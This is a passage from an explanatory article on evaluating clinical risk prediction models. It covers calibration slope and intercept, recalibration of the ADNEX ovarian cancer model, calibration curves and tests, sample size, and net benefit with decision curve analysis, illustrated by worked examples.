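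The *calibration slope* is b in the slope model, and its ideal value is 1. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, the actual log-odds are half the predicted log-odds, so the actual odds are the square root of the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 90% has odds of 9, so the actual odds are 3 and the actual risk is 75%. A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, so the actual odds are 1/3 and the actual risk is 25%. When the predicted risk is 50%, the actual risk is also 50%. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too moderate.

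The slope model also has an intercept, a, which is the log-odds of the event for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, where logit(p) is 0. A clinic may have few such patients, and a does not measure whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. If b is again 0.5 and a is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%, and patients with a predicted risk of 1% have an actual risk of about 9%. Among 1,000 patients of each kind, the predicted risks add up to 110 events, but 341 occur.

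The problem shows up in the intercept model. With b fixed at 1, the regression can only shift every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The fitted shift, about 1.4 here, makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. The slope comes from the other model, in which b can vary. In that model a can vary too, so that an error in the overall level doesn't distort the slope. The guide to the CalibrationCurves software on CRAN, the archive for the statistical language R, gives the same two equations and uses each for the same purpose.

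Researchers sometimes interpret the intercept or slope backwards. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* wrongly describes an intercept above 0 as overestimation, and a supplementary table by Van Calster and colleagues reverses the meaning of the slope. Converting one predicted risk by hand, as above, is a quick way to check the direction.

### Overfitting and slopes below 1

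The usual cause of a slope below 1 is *overfitting*, in which a model learns chance patterns in its development data as well as real ones. Some combinations of characteristics will, by chance, have been unusually common among the development patients who had the event. An overfitted model predicts a very high risk for new patients with those combinations. The chance pattern does not recur in new patients, so the highest predicted risks are too high and the lowest too low.

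This can happen even when the formula has the right form. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues fitted such a formula to 100 simulated patients and tested it on 10,000 others. The calibration slope was 0.80. One predictor that raised the true risk had a negative coefficient, so it lowered the predicted risk. When they fitted the formula to 10,000 patients instead, the slope in new patients was 1.00.

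Newer methods reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared established methods with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on simulated data tables. The comparison used simulated patients whose true risks were known. With 200 development patients and an event rate of 10%, a form of logistic regression designed for small samples had a median slope of 0.72 to 0.75. The foundation model TabPFN-3.5 erred slightly in the other direction, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 in samples of 200 and 500.

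Larger samples usually improved calibration, but often not enough. Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the true average, its calibration intercept within 0.1 of 0 and its slope within 0.1 of 1. (The limit for the average was tighter when the event rate was 3%.) With 3,000 development patients, the logistic regression and the two better foundation models met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, and in 35% to 50% at an event rate of 3%. The third foundation model, TabICLv2, met the standard less often with 3,000 development patients than with 1,000 at event rates of 3% and 10%.

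A low slope can also have other causes. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In Innsbruck, the model had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high and too extreme. Overfitting alone is unlikely to explain the low slope because the model was developed on so many patients. Differences between hospitals probably contributed.

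### Recalibrating ADNEX

ADNEX's developers built it with data from 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. The later test included 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. In that test, 23% more women had cancer than the predicted risks implied (*observed-to-expected ratio* 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29). The intercept of 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) also shows that the predicted risks were too low, but the slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) shows that their spread was about right.

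Van Calster and colleagues made the correction described in the previous section by fitting the slope model to these women's data and replacing each predicted risk with the fitted model's estimate. Machine learning researchers call almost the same method *Platt scaling*.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
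| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 79% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy at a 10% threshold | 80% | 70% |
| F1 at a 10% threshold | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Van Calster and colleagues calculated the ratio, intercept and slope on the same women they had used for the correction, so the perfect values do not show that the correction would work for other patients. The Brier score is better evidence. Its improvement may also be slightly overstated, but a correction with only two adjustable numbers can overfit 894 patients only slightly. The AUROC could not change, because the correction keeps the patients in the same order of predicted risk.

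Recalibrating ADNEX lowered its accuracy at the 10% cut-off because it moved the effective cut-off further from an actual risk of 50%, where accuracy is highest. Before recalibration, a predicted risk of 10% meant an actual risk of about 20%, so anyone who used a 10% cut-off was in effect using one of 20%. Recalibration moved the cut-off back to the intended 10%.

Based on the reported sensitivity and specificity, the number of women at or above the cut-off rose from 578 to about 696. Of the 118 additional women, about 13 had cancer and 105 did not. Measured by accuracy, the change corrected 13 errors and added 105. At a 10% threshold, however, finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations, so finding 13 is worth 117, slightly more than the 105 added false positives. The gain is small because about 11% of the additional women had cancer, just above the threshold.

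Balanced accuracy and F1 fell for similar reasons. The average absolute difference between predicted risk and outcome, which is also an improper measure, improved slightly, from 0.243 to 0.237. Improper measures can improve or worsen when predicted risks become more correct, so a change in one is poor evidence of whether the correction helped.

A hospital needs enough local patients to recalibrate a model well. In Ebrahim's simulations, recalibrating on 100 local patients often made a model worse. In one scenario, the average gap between TabPFN-3.5's predictions and the true risks rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points because the correction fitted random variation in those 100 patients. Recalibrating on 500 local patients helped models that had been poor, but if a model had been developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, even recalibrating on 500 tended to make it slightly worse.

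Recalibration helped most when the event rate had changed. Ebrahim also used data from a stroke trial in which 80% of patients in one population died or became dependent on others, compared with 55% in another. The average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency was 20 to 22 percentage points for the logistic regression and the foundation models. Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the gap to between 1.4 and 2.3 points.

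A simpler correction changes only the intercept, which adjusts the average predicted risk but not the spread of the predictions. A more thorough one, refitting, re-estimates the effect of each predictor. Refitting can also improve how the model ranks patients by risk, but it needs more data. The Innsbruck researchers refitted the coronary model, and its predicted risks then agreed better with the observed risks.

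### Curves, single numbers and tests

A *calibration curve* plots the observed frequency of the event against the predicted risk. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Most patients have a predicted risk that nobody else shares, so evaluators have to estimate the observed frequency from patients with similar risks. They can divide the patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or draw a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. Grouping is simpler, but the plot depends on where the groups begin and end, and patients with quite different risks can fall into the same group. ADNEX's smoothed curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so its predicted risks were too low across nearly the whole range.

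Machine learning researchers often reduce the grouped plot to one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group) × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|

For ADNEX it was 0.091, an average gap of about nine percentage points, and it fell to 0.017 after recalibration.

The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not show whether risks are too high or too low. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* reports several models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. Two of them had similar ECEs, 0.099 and 0.082, but their slopes were 0.65 and 1.49. The first model's risks were too extreme and the second's were too moderate, so they needed opposite corrections.

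The ECE also makes good models look worse than they are. In a group of 100 patients who all have a true risk of 30%, the observed frequency will typically differ from 30% by three or four percentage points by chance. The formula counts every gap as positive, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. When Van Calster and colleagues calculated the ECE for the true risks in their simulation, the average was 0.033 in samples of 1,000 patients, although the correct value was 0. Comparing two models' ECEs can therefore be misleading if they were calculated on samples of different sizes.

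The *Hosmer–Lemeshow test* also divides patients into groups, usually ten, and compares the observed and expected number of events in each. It produces a p-value, which depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose a group has a predicted risk of 10% and an observed frequency of 13%. Among 100 patients, that is three more events than expected, which is well within chance. Among 10,000 patients, it is 300 more, about ten times the typical chance variation. The error in the predicted risks is the same in both cases. The p-value does not show the size or direction of this error, or whether the error would change any treatment.

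Critics also say that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test misses too many errors in predicted risks. Ebrahim's simulations support this, though the difference from a newer test, EDGE, was moderate. When predicted risks were wrong by one percentage point on average, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detected the error in 35% of samples and EDGE detected it in 40%. Across the four error sizes compared, the largest difference between the tests was 12 percentage points.

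Ebrahim recommends tests, including EDGE and the Cox test, which checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve with confidence intervals, and one of Ebrahim's own results favours the curve. One rule in the simulations recalibrated a model if it failed the Cox test, then checked it again with EDGE. Only about half of the models that passed this second check were adequately calibrated. Passing a test is weak evidence that the predicted risks are right, whereas a curve with wide confidence intervals shows the uncertainty.

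A calibration curve can also show which predicted risks are inaccurate. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model for patients with iron deficiency anaemia. Predicted risks were accurate up to about 17%. About 92% of patients were in this range, so an average over all patients would mostly reflect the accurate predictions. Above this range, a predicted risk of 30% meant an actual risk of about 20%. That error would not change a referral decision at a threshold of, say, 5%, because both figures are far above it, but it would matter to a patient whose doctor told them their risk was 30%.

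A single curve for all patients cannot show errors that cancel out between subgroups with the same predicted risk, such as the younger and older women in the earlier example, so evaluators have to plot the subgroups separately. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX in women before and after menopause. The malnutrition study compared calibration by race, gender, hospital and type of insurer for a model already in use. Each further division leaves fewer patients per curve, so researchers can check only a few subgroups reliably.

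### How many patients a calibration curve needs

Small studies can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed that the model's predicted risks were exactly right. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the calibration curves showed observed frequencies from 0 to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, observed frequencies ranged from about 60% to 100%.

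A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event, and Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, consider 200 or more ideal. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues accept 100 patients with the event and 100 without it for estimating the calibration intercept and slope, but ask for 200 of each for a calibration curve. These numbers require a large study when the event is rare. At a prevalence of 3%, a study needs about 6,700 patients to include 200 with the event.

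Riley and colleagues object that such rules ignore how the predicted risks are distributed. They calculate the sample size for each model separately, then simulate how much the curve would vary from study to study. For the covid-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorate, the results were:

| Patients | Patients with the event | Spread of the curves in most of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
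| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 percentage points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 percentage points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 percentage points |

The recommended sample size is 949 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope about 0.3 wide. Estimating the AUROC precisely would take only 347 patients. A study large enough to measure how well a model ranks patients by risk can therefore be far too small to measure its calibration. If the predicted risks covered a narrower range, estimating the slope would take more than 949 patients.

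Precision matters most around the decision threshold. With 200 events, the curves for the covid-19 model spanned at least 15 percentage points over most of the range. For a threshold between 5% and 10%, a study of this size could not reliably show whether patients at the threshold should receive treatment.

Some researchers think a precise estimate of the calibration slope doesn't justify a much larger sample when the main question is whether the model improves decisions. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes a case where estimating the slope precisely raised the required sample from 522 to 1,181 patients. The expected gain in net benefit was only 8.8%, and the paper settles on 522. The smaller sample leaves more uncertainty about how accurate the predicted risks are, which is a disadvantage if clinicians also quote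 them to patients.

Testing a model on more patients cannot remove all the uncertainty about its performance, because its developers would have produced a somewhat different model if they had recruited different patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate this uncertainty about the model from the uncertainty due to the limited size of the test sample. In their case study, uncertainty about the model accounted for 78% of the total variance for the calibration slope, but only 12% for the Brier score. Doubling the number of test patients would halve the remaining 22% for the slope, reducing the total variance by only about 11%.

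A hospital that will use one fixed formula may care only about how that formula performs, and the usual confidence interval covers this. The wider interval matters to someone deciding whether to collect more test patients or redevelop the model on a larger sample. For the slope in this case study, a larger development sample would reduce the uncertainty more than additional test patients would.

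## Net benefit and decision curves

Surgeons choosing between an advanced operation for ovarian cancer and a conservative one could ignore the ADNEX model and give every woman the advanced operation, or give it to none. The model is worth using only if it leads to better results than both policies, and net benefit measures all three on the same scale.

The idea of scoring predictions by their gains and losses goes back to an 1884 paper by C. S. Peirce. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) used the decision threshold to set the weight of an unnecessary treatment and plotted the resulting net benefit over a range of thresholds. Their method needs only that range and the data used to test the model.

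### Deriving net benefit from the threshold

In the first section, B was what a patient with the event gains from treatment, H was what a patient without the event loses by it, and the decision threshold t was H / (H + B). Suppose that clinicians treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least t. Among n patients, TP are true positives, who each gain B, and FP are false positives, who each lose H. The other patients go untreated, as they would if clinicians treated no one. The total gain over treating no one is therefore

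B × TP − H × FP

Dividing by n gives the gain per patient. Dividing by B as well changes the unit to the benefit of treating one patient who has the event:

TP/n − (FP/n) × H/B

H/B equals the odds of the threshold, t / (1 − t), so

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold already fixes the ratio of H to B, so nobody has to assign a value to either. But the formula is valid only if the threshold reflects the real benefits and harms of the treatment, as Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*. A threshold t chosen for statistical convenience still gives a result, but one that has no meaning for patients.

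Treating no one produces no true positives and no false positives, so its net benefit is 0. Treating everyone turns all patients with the event into true positives and all the others into false positives. If π is the prevalence,

NB of treating everyone = π − (1 − π) × t / (1 − t)

The net benefit of treating everyone falls as the threshold t rises, reaches 0 when t equals the prevalence π, and is negative above that. The highest net benefit any strategy can have is π, which it reaches by treating every patient with the event and nobody else.

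### ADNEX at a threshold of 10%

In the test on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 had a benign one. At a 10% cut-off, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones. The odds of the threshold are 1/9, so:

ADNEX: 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Advanced surgery for everyone: 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

A net benefit of 0.443 is equivalent to giving the advanced operation to 443 women with cancer out of every 1,000 women tested, and to no one without cancer. Surgeons could get most of that benefit without the model by giving every woman the advanced operation, because nearly half of these women had cancer and the threshold is low. ADNEX adds only the difference, 0.0144 before rounding.

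The difference comes from the 316 women whom ADNEX did not flag. Of these, 296 had benign tumours and avoided an unnecessary advanced operation, and 20 had cancers the model missed. If nine unnecessary operations count as much as one missed cancer, avoiding 296 operations offsets 32.9 missed cancers. Subtracting the 20 missed cancers leaves 12.9, and dividing by 894 gives 0.0144.

A difference this small is hard to interpret, and Van Calster and colleagues suggest using the *test tradeoff*, which is 1 divided by the gain in net benefit. For ADNEX it is 1 / 0.0144, or about 69, which means surgeons would have to assess about 69 women with the model to gain the equivalent of one extra true positive, with no added false positives. This is easier to justify if the women have already had the ultrasound scan and blood test, and a surgeon only needs to enter the results, than if each woman needs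 a new scan.

The same gain can be stated as operations avoided. Each true positive is worth nine false positives, so multiplying 0.0144 by 9 gives 0.13, or 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women with no additional missed cancers. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend this form when clinicians currently treat everyone. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, formally define it as a separate measure, the net benefit for the untreated.

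Net benefit as calculated so far ignores the burden of the assessment itself, which would be a fair objection if a model required an invasive or expensive test. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe a correction called *test harm*. The researcher asks clinicians how many patients they would test, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. Clinicians who would order at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one high-grade prostate cancer put the harm of each scan at 1/30, or 0.033. The researcher then subtracts this harm from the model's net benefit at every threshold. A test harm of that size would reduce ADNEX's net benefit from 0.443 to 0.409, well below that of advanced surgery for everyone. The two policies would have equal net benefit at a test harm of 1/69.

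### When a model beats treating everyone or no one

Linard Hoessly, in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, translates net benefit into two event rates that clinicians can check directly. Let s be the share of patients whom the model flags and r the event rate among them. Then TP/n is s × r and FP/n is s × (1 − r). Putting these into the formula gives

NB(t) = s × (r − t) / (1 − t)

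Net benefit is above 0 exactly when r is above t. A model is therefore better than treating no one if, and only if, the event rate among the flagged patients exceeds the threshold. A similar calculation gives the model's advantage over treating everyone, where u is the event rate among the patients it does not flag:

NB(t) − NB of treating everyone = (1 − s) × (t − u) / (1 − t)

This is above 0 exactly when the unflagged patients' event rate, u, is below the threshold, t. In that case, leaving them untreated is better than treating them.

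ADNEX meets both conditions at a 10% threshold. Cancer was present in 414 of the 578 flagged women (72%) and 20 of the 316 others (6.3%). The first condition was easy to meet because 49% of all the women had cancer, so even a random selection would have exceeded 10%. Treating everyone is the harder policy to beat when the threshold is below the prevalence, and treating no one is harder to beat when the threshold is above it.

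A model that overestimates risk can fail the first condition, because it flags patients whose true risk is below the threshold, which lowers the flagged group's event rate. Kerr and colleagues describe a model that doubles every risk, used with a threshold of 6%. Patients with a predicted risk between 6% and 12% are treated, although their true risk is only 3% to 6%. This probably happened with Framingham, the cardiovascular model that overestimated risk in British patients. Vickers and colleagues reported in 2016 that its net benefit at one widely used cut-off was zero or negative. The event rate among the people it flagged at that cut-off was therefore no higher than the cut-off itself, and treating no one would have been at least as good.

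The second condition can fail when a model underestimates risk, because patients who need treatment end up in the unflagged group and raise its event rate. A Canadian study compared two models for deciding which men with raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer, should have a biopsy. The Sunnybrook model ranked patients better than the other (AUROC 0.67 versus 0.61), but its calibration was imperfect. Neither model did better than biopsying every man unless the threshold was above 30%, which few men would choose. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues attribute a failure in this study to underestimated risks.

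ADNEX also underestimated risk, though not by enough to fail Hoessly's conditions. As the previous section described, recalibration moved 118 more women above the 10% cut-off, and about 11% of them had cancer. About 7 of the remaining 198 women (3.5%) had cancer. The original 6.3% rate among unflagged women was therefore an average of a large group well below the threshold and a smaller group slightly above it. Hoessly's conditions apply to the flagged and unflagged women as whole groups, so a model can meet both conditions and still give some patients the wrong advice.

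Conversely, wrong risk predictions do not always cause harm. Hoessly describes a model that predicts 80% for patients whose true risk is 90%, and 20% for patients whose true risk is 10%. The model is badly calibrated, but if the two groups are the same size, it never does worse than treating everyone or treating no one, at any threshold. But at a threshold of 15% it is no better than treating everyone, because it also flags the patients whose true risk is 10%.

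### Reading a decision curve

A *decision curve* plots net benefit on the vertical axis against the decision threshold on the horizontal axis. It normally includes a curve for treating everyone, which slopes downwards, and a flat line at 0 for treating no one. The reader picks a threshold that suits the treatment and looks for the highest line at that threshold.

The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. Of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 have high-grade prostate cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with high-grade cancer. Doctors could biopsy every man, or only the 72 with a high marker. The table gives the net benefit of each policy per 100 men.

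| Threshold | Biopsy every man | Biopsy if the marker is high | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1 | 19.4 | Every man |
| 10% | 16.7 | 16.4 | Every man |
| 20% | 6.3 | 9.5 | Marker |

Hoessly's conditions give the thresholds at which the lines cross. Among the 28 men with a low marker, 3 (10.7%) have high-grade cancer, so using the marker is better than biopsying everyone only at thresholds above 10.7%. Among the 72 men with a high marker, 22 (30.6%) have high-grade cancer, so biopsying no one is better at thresholds above 30.6%. The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are not enough to determine these two thresholds, which also depend on the prevalence.

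Unlike this marker, a risk model flags a group that changes with the threshold. At a very low threshold it flags almost everyone, so its curve starts close to the one for treating everyone. At a very high threshold it flags almost no one, and its curve approaches 0. Decision curves are most informative between these extremes. ADNEX's curve was above both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

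Other models do less well at low thresholds. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) tests a model that uses heart ultrasound to detect an aortic valve with two flaps instead of three. At thresholds below about 23%, acting on every patient was slightly better than using the model. The paper links this to the high prevalence of the defect among the patients studied. High prevalence makes acting on every patient harder to beat, but it cannot by itself make a model do worse, since a moderately calibrated model would do at least as well on average. By Hoessly's second condition, the patients whose predicted risk was below the threshold must have had the defect at a rate above the threshold, either by chance or because the model underestimated their risk.

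### Choosing the range of thresholds

This weakness matters only if a clinician would use a threshold below 23%. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises choosing the thresholds in advance, after discussion with clinical experts and groups of patients. Researchers who choose them after seeing the curve could report only the range where their model does well.

The discussion can produce a range instead of an exact figure. In the 2016 paper, an imagined urologist explains a range of 5% to 20% for prostate biopsy. The urologist would do at most about 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. Some colleagues would act at 6% or 7%. The urologist considers a threshold below 5% too low, because about 5% of all 70-year-old men have high-grade disease and biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of patients. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if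 their risk were above 20%.

For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues consider a risk below 5% always too low for advanced surgery and a risk above 40% always too high for conservative surgery. If everyone agrees on one threshold, researchers need only the net benefit at that threshold, not a whole curve.

### Common misreadings

A decision curve cannot show which threshold to use. A researcher can draw one from only each patient's predicted risk and outcome, and those data contain no information about how much a treatment helps or harms anyone. Some readers mistakenly choose the threshold where net benefit is highest, which is usually very low because most curves slope downwards. Others choose the threshold where the gap between the model and the two simple policies is widest, which Kerr and colleagues say tends to be high.

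A related mistake is to compare a decision curve's heights at different thresholds. ADNEX's net benefit is higher at 5% than at 40%, but this does not mean the model is more useful to a surgeon whose threshold is 5%. Treating everyone also has a much higher net benefit at 5% (about 0.46) than at 40% (about 0.14), so the model has less room to improve on it at 5%.

A decision curve helps a hospital decide whether to adopt a model. Doctors who then use the model don't need to consult the curve for each patient; they need only the patient's predicted risk and a threshold. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues compare the curve to the p-value from a drug trial, which helps establish whether the drug works but which doctors don't look up before each prescription.

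### Patients with different thresholds

A decision curve can sometimes show that disagreement about thresholds, an obvious objection to net benefit, doesn't matter. For example, surgeons with thresholds of 5% and 40% would both do better with ADNEX than without it, provided that they treat similar patients. The 2019 guide concludes that a model with the highest net benefit throughout the reasonable range of thresholds is the right choice whatever a patient prefers.

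Kerr and colleagues show that this can be wrong. In their example, two models have almost identical decision curves for a whole population, with model I slightly ahead. The population has two groups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other 60%. Only model I performs equally well in both groups.

| | Model I | Model II, from the population's curve | Model II, within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
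| Group 1, threshold 40% | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Group 2, threshold 60% | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.191 |

Anyone relying on the population's decision curve would choose model I for everyone, although model II is clearly better for group 2. The curve shows the net benefit of applying one threshold to the whole population, which may differ from the net benefit within the group that has that threshold.

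The size of the problem depends on why patients' thresholds differ. If some patients dislike surgery more than others for reasons unrelated to their risk or to how well the model predicts it, the population's curve still applies to them. If older patients have a higher threshold because surgery is more dangerous for them, the curve may mislead, since age probably also affects their risk of the event. Kerr and colleagues recommend drawing a separate curve for each group in that case. They add that decision curves cannot help if every patient has their own balance of benefit and harm, because net benefit describes a policy for a population.

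### Sampling error

Most published decision curves have no confidence intervals. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) defend this departure from usual statistical practice in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*. They argue that a person who must take one of two buses to catch a train should take the one that is more often on time, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Similarly, a doctor who sees a patient tomorrow must decide whether to order a biopsy and cannot wait for more data.

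They also calculate how many patients a study would need to show a statistically significant difference in net benefit. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, a quarter of whom have high-grade prostate cancer, a well-calibrated model has a net benefit of 0.167 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.157 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing 9 men in every 100 a biopsy without missing any cancers, but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result at this threshold, and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. Comparing two models would require even larger samples.

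Other statisticians disagree. In a 2019 editorial, Kerr, Marsh and Janes argue that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially where clinicians currently treat no one. Hoessly also recommends confidence bands. The comparison with the buses is also imperfect, because both buses cost the passenger the same, whereas a hospital that adopts a model has to pay for software and training. Choosing the option with the higher estimate is sound only if the estimate includes these costs, and net benefit leaves them out unless researchers subtract a test harm.

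The two sides disagree less about further research. If the data leave open a real possibility that the model does substantial harm, Vickers and colleagues would still use it for now but would want another validation study. They suggest reporting the probability that the model is the best of the available strategies. A probability close to 1 would leave little doubt, while one just above 0.5 would be a reason to collect more data. This probability seems more useful than a significance test, because a hospital can see from it how likely the choice is to be a mistake.

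### Limited capacity and unequal benefits

Net benefit is calculated as if every flagged patient receives the treatment. If the hospitals in the ADNEX study could perform only 300 advanced operations for the 894 women, and gave them to flagged women in order of arrival, on average 215 of the 300 would have cancer and net benefit would fall from 0.443 to 0.230. The same limit would also affect a policy of advanced surgery for everyone. If 300 women received it in order of arrival without the model, about 146 would have cancer and net benefit would be 0.144. The shortage roughly halves the net benefit of using ADNEX, but it increases the model's advantage over advanced surgery for everyone from 0.014 to 0.086.

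Operating first on the women with the highest predicted risks would probably do better than either. The effective cut-off would then depend on the number of places, an approach that Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) mention for fixed budgets in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. A decision curve that doesn't account for capacity can therefore give wrong estimates of both how much good a model will do and how much better it is than the alternative.

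Net benefit also assumes that treatment helps every patient with the event equally and harms every patient without it equally, whatever their predicted risk. The threshold accounts for the average effect of treatment, but a single threshold cannot fit a drug that works well in some high-risk patients and hardly at all in others.

If a randomised trial has measured the effect of treatment, researchers can use its results directly. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* defines net benefit for such cases as

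decrease in event rate − treatment rate × T

where T is the harm of treating one patient divided by the harm of one event. To take an invented example, suppose that treating everyone reduces the event rate from 10% to 7% and T is 0.02. The net benefit is 0.03 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.01. If a model identifies the half of the patients who benefit most, and treating only them reduces the event rate to 7.5%, the net benefit is 0.025 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.015. The model improves the result by sparing patients who would gain little, even though slightly more events occur. This method needs trial data, while the ordinary formula needs only predicted risks and outcomes.

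Net benefit also assumes that clinicians act on their thresholds. Vickers and colleagues (2016) concede that an anxious doctor might not, and that studies of what clinicians do with a model are sometimes also needed.

### Other measures of clinical usefulness

Several alternatives use the same information as net benefit. The table compares two of them for the 894 women, at a threshold of 10%.

| Measure | ADNEX | Advanced surgery for everyone | Advanced surgery for no one |
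|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.428 | 0 |
| Standardised net benefit | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0 |
| Expected cost (lower is better) | 0.385 | 0.515 | 4.369 |

*Standardised net benefit* is net benefit divided by the prevalence, so its maximum is always 1. ADNEX's 0.912 means using the model is as good as finding 91% of the cancers with no false positives. Kerr and colleagues find the standardised version easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how many patients would benefit. A model for a disease with 1% prevalence could also score 0.912, but that would be equivalent to only 9 true positives per 1,000 patients, compared with 443 for ADNEX.

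*Expected cost* is the weighted total of errors, as calculated for tools A and B in the second section, divided by the number of patients. A miss again counts as nine false alarms. At any one threshold, the model with the lower expected cost also has the higher net benefit. At a 10% threshold, net benefit is 0.058 for tool A and 0.075 for tool B, so tool B also does better on this measure, although it is less accurate.

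Net benefit uses the decision threshold as the cut-off on the model's output, whereas researchers calculating expected cost often search for the cut-off that gives the lowest cost. For ADNEX, this was a predicted risk of 6%, with a cost of 0.35. The best cut-off was below 10% because ADNEX's predicted risks were too low, so the search partly corrected the model. Such a correction may not work elsewhere, and Millard and colleagues warn that costs calculated this way are likely to be optimistic. They suggest applying the same idea to decision curves by adding a line that shows the highest net benefit recalibration could achieve. If there is a large gap between this line and the model's curve, hospitals should try to correct the predicted risks before rejecting the model.

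Some researchers would like a single number that summarizes net benefit across the whole range of thresholds. One candidate is the area under the decision curve, but it may combine values in different units, because net benefit is measured in units of B, and B may differ from one threshold to another. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two groups of patients. Treatment hardly matters for the first group, whose threshold is 10%, but is a matter of life and death for the second, whose threshold is 11%. An average that counts both groups equally would be misleading.

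Their solution, the *continuous net benefit*, simplifies in the notation used here to an average of NB(t) in which each threshold is weighted by B, the benefit of treating a patient with the event at that threshold. This weighting puts all the thresholds back on a common scale. The measure also works when one model guides several decisions. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins, the net benefit of using the model for the programme counts half as much as that of using it for statins.

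The weights are hard to choose. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease, using data from the Framingham Heart Study, and chose their weights for lifestyle advice and monitoring after a discussion with one clinician. With these weights, the full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people and a smaller model scored 7.3. A plain average over thresholds from 5% to 10% gave 8.5 and 7.7 and ranked all four methods in the same order. Weighting changed little here, though it could matter more for models whose curves cross. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend the weighted average only as a supplement to the decision curve.

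The same problem affects developers who train models to maximise net benefit directly. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) build simple point scores that maximise a weighted sum of net benefit over chosen thresholds. If the weights depend only on the spacing between thresholds, the score maximises the area under the decision curve, which means assuming that a true positive is worth the same at every threshold.

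A full cost-effectiveness analysis drops most of these simplifications. It can include the price of the model and the treatment, the effects on length and quality of life, and the chance of each complication. Researchers have to estimate all of these, while a decision curve needs only a range of thresholds. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues treats the curve as a first step. A full analysis may be unnecessary if the curve shows that a model has no benefit at any reasonable threshold, but it may be worth the work if the advantage is small or depends on the threshold, as with ADNEX's one extra true positive per 69 women at 10%.

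## Advisors that give a recommendation instead of a risk

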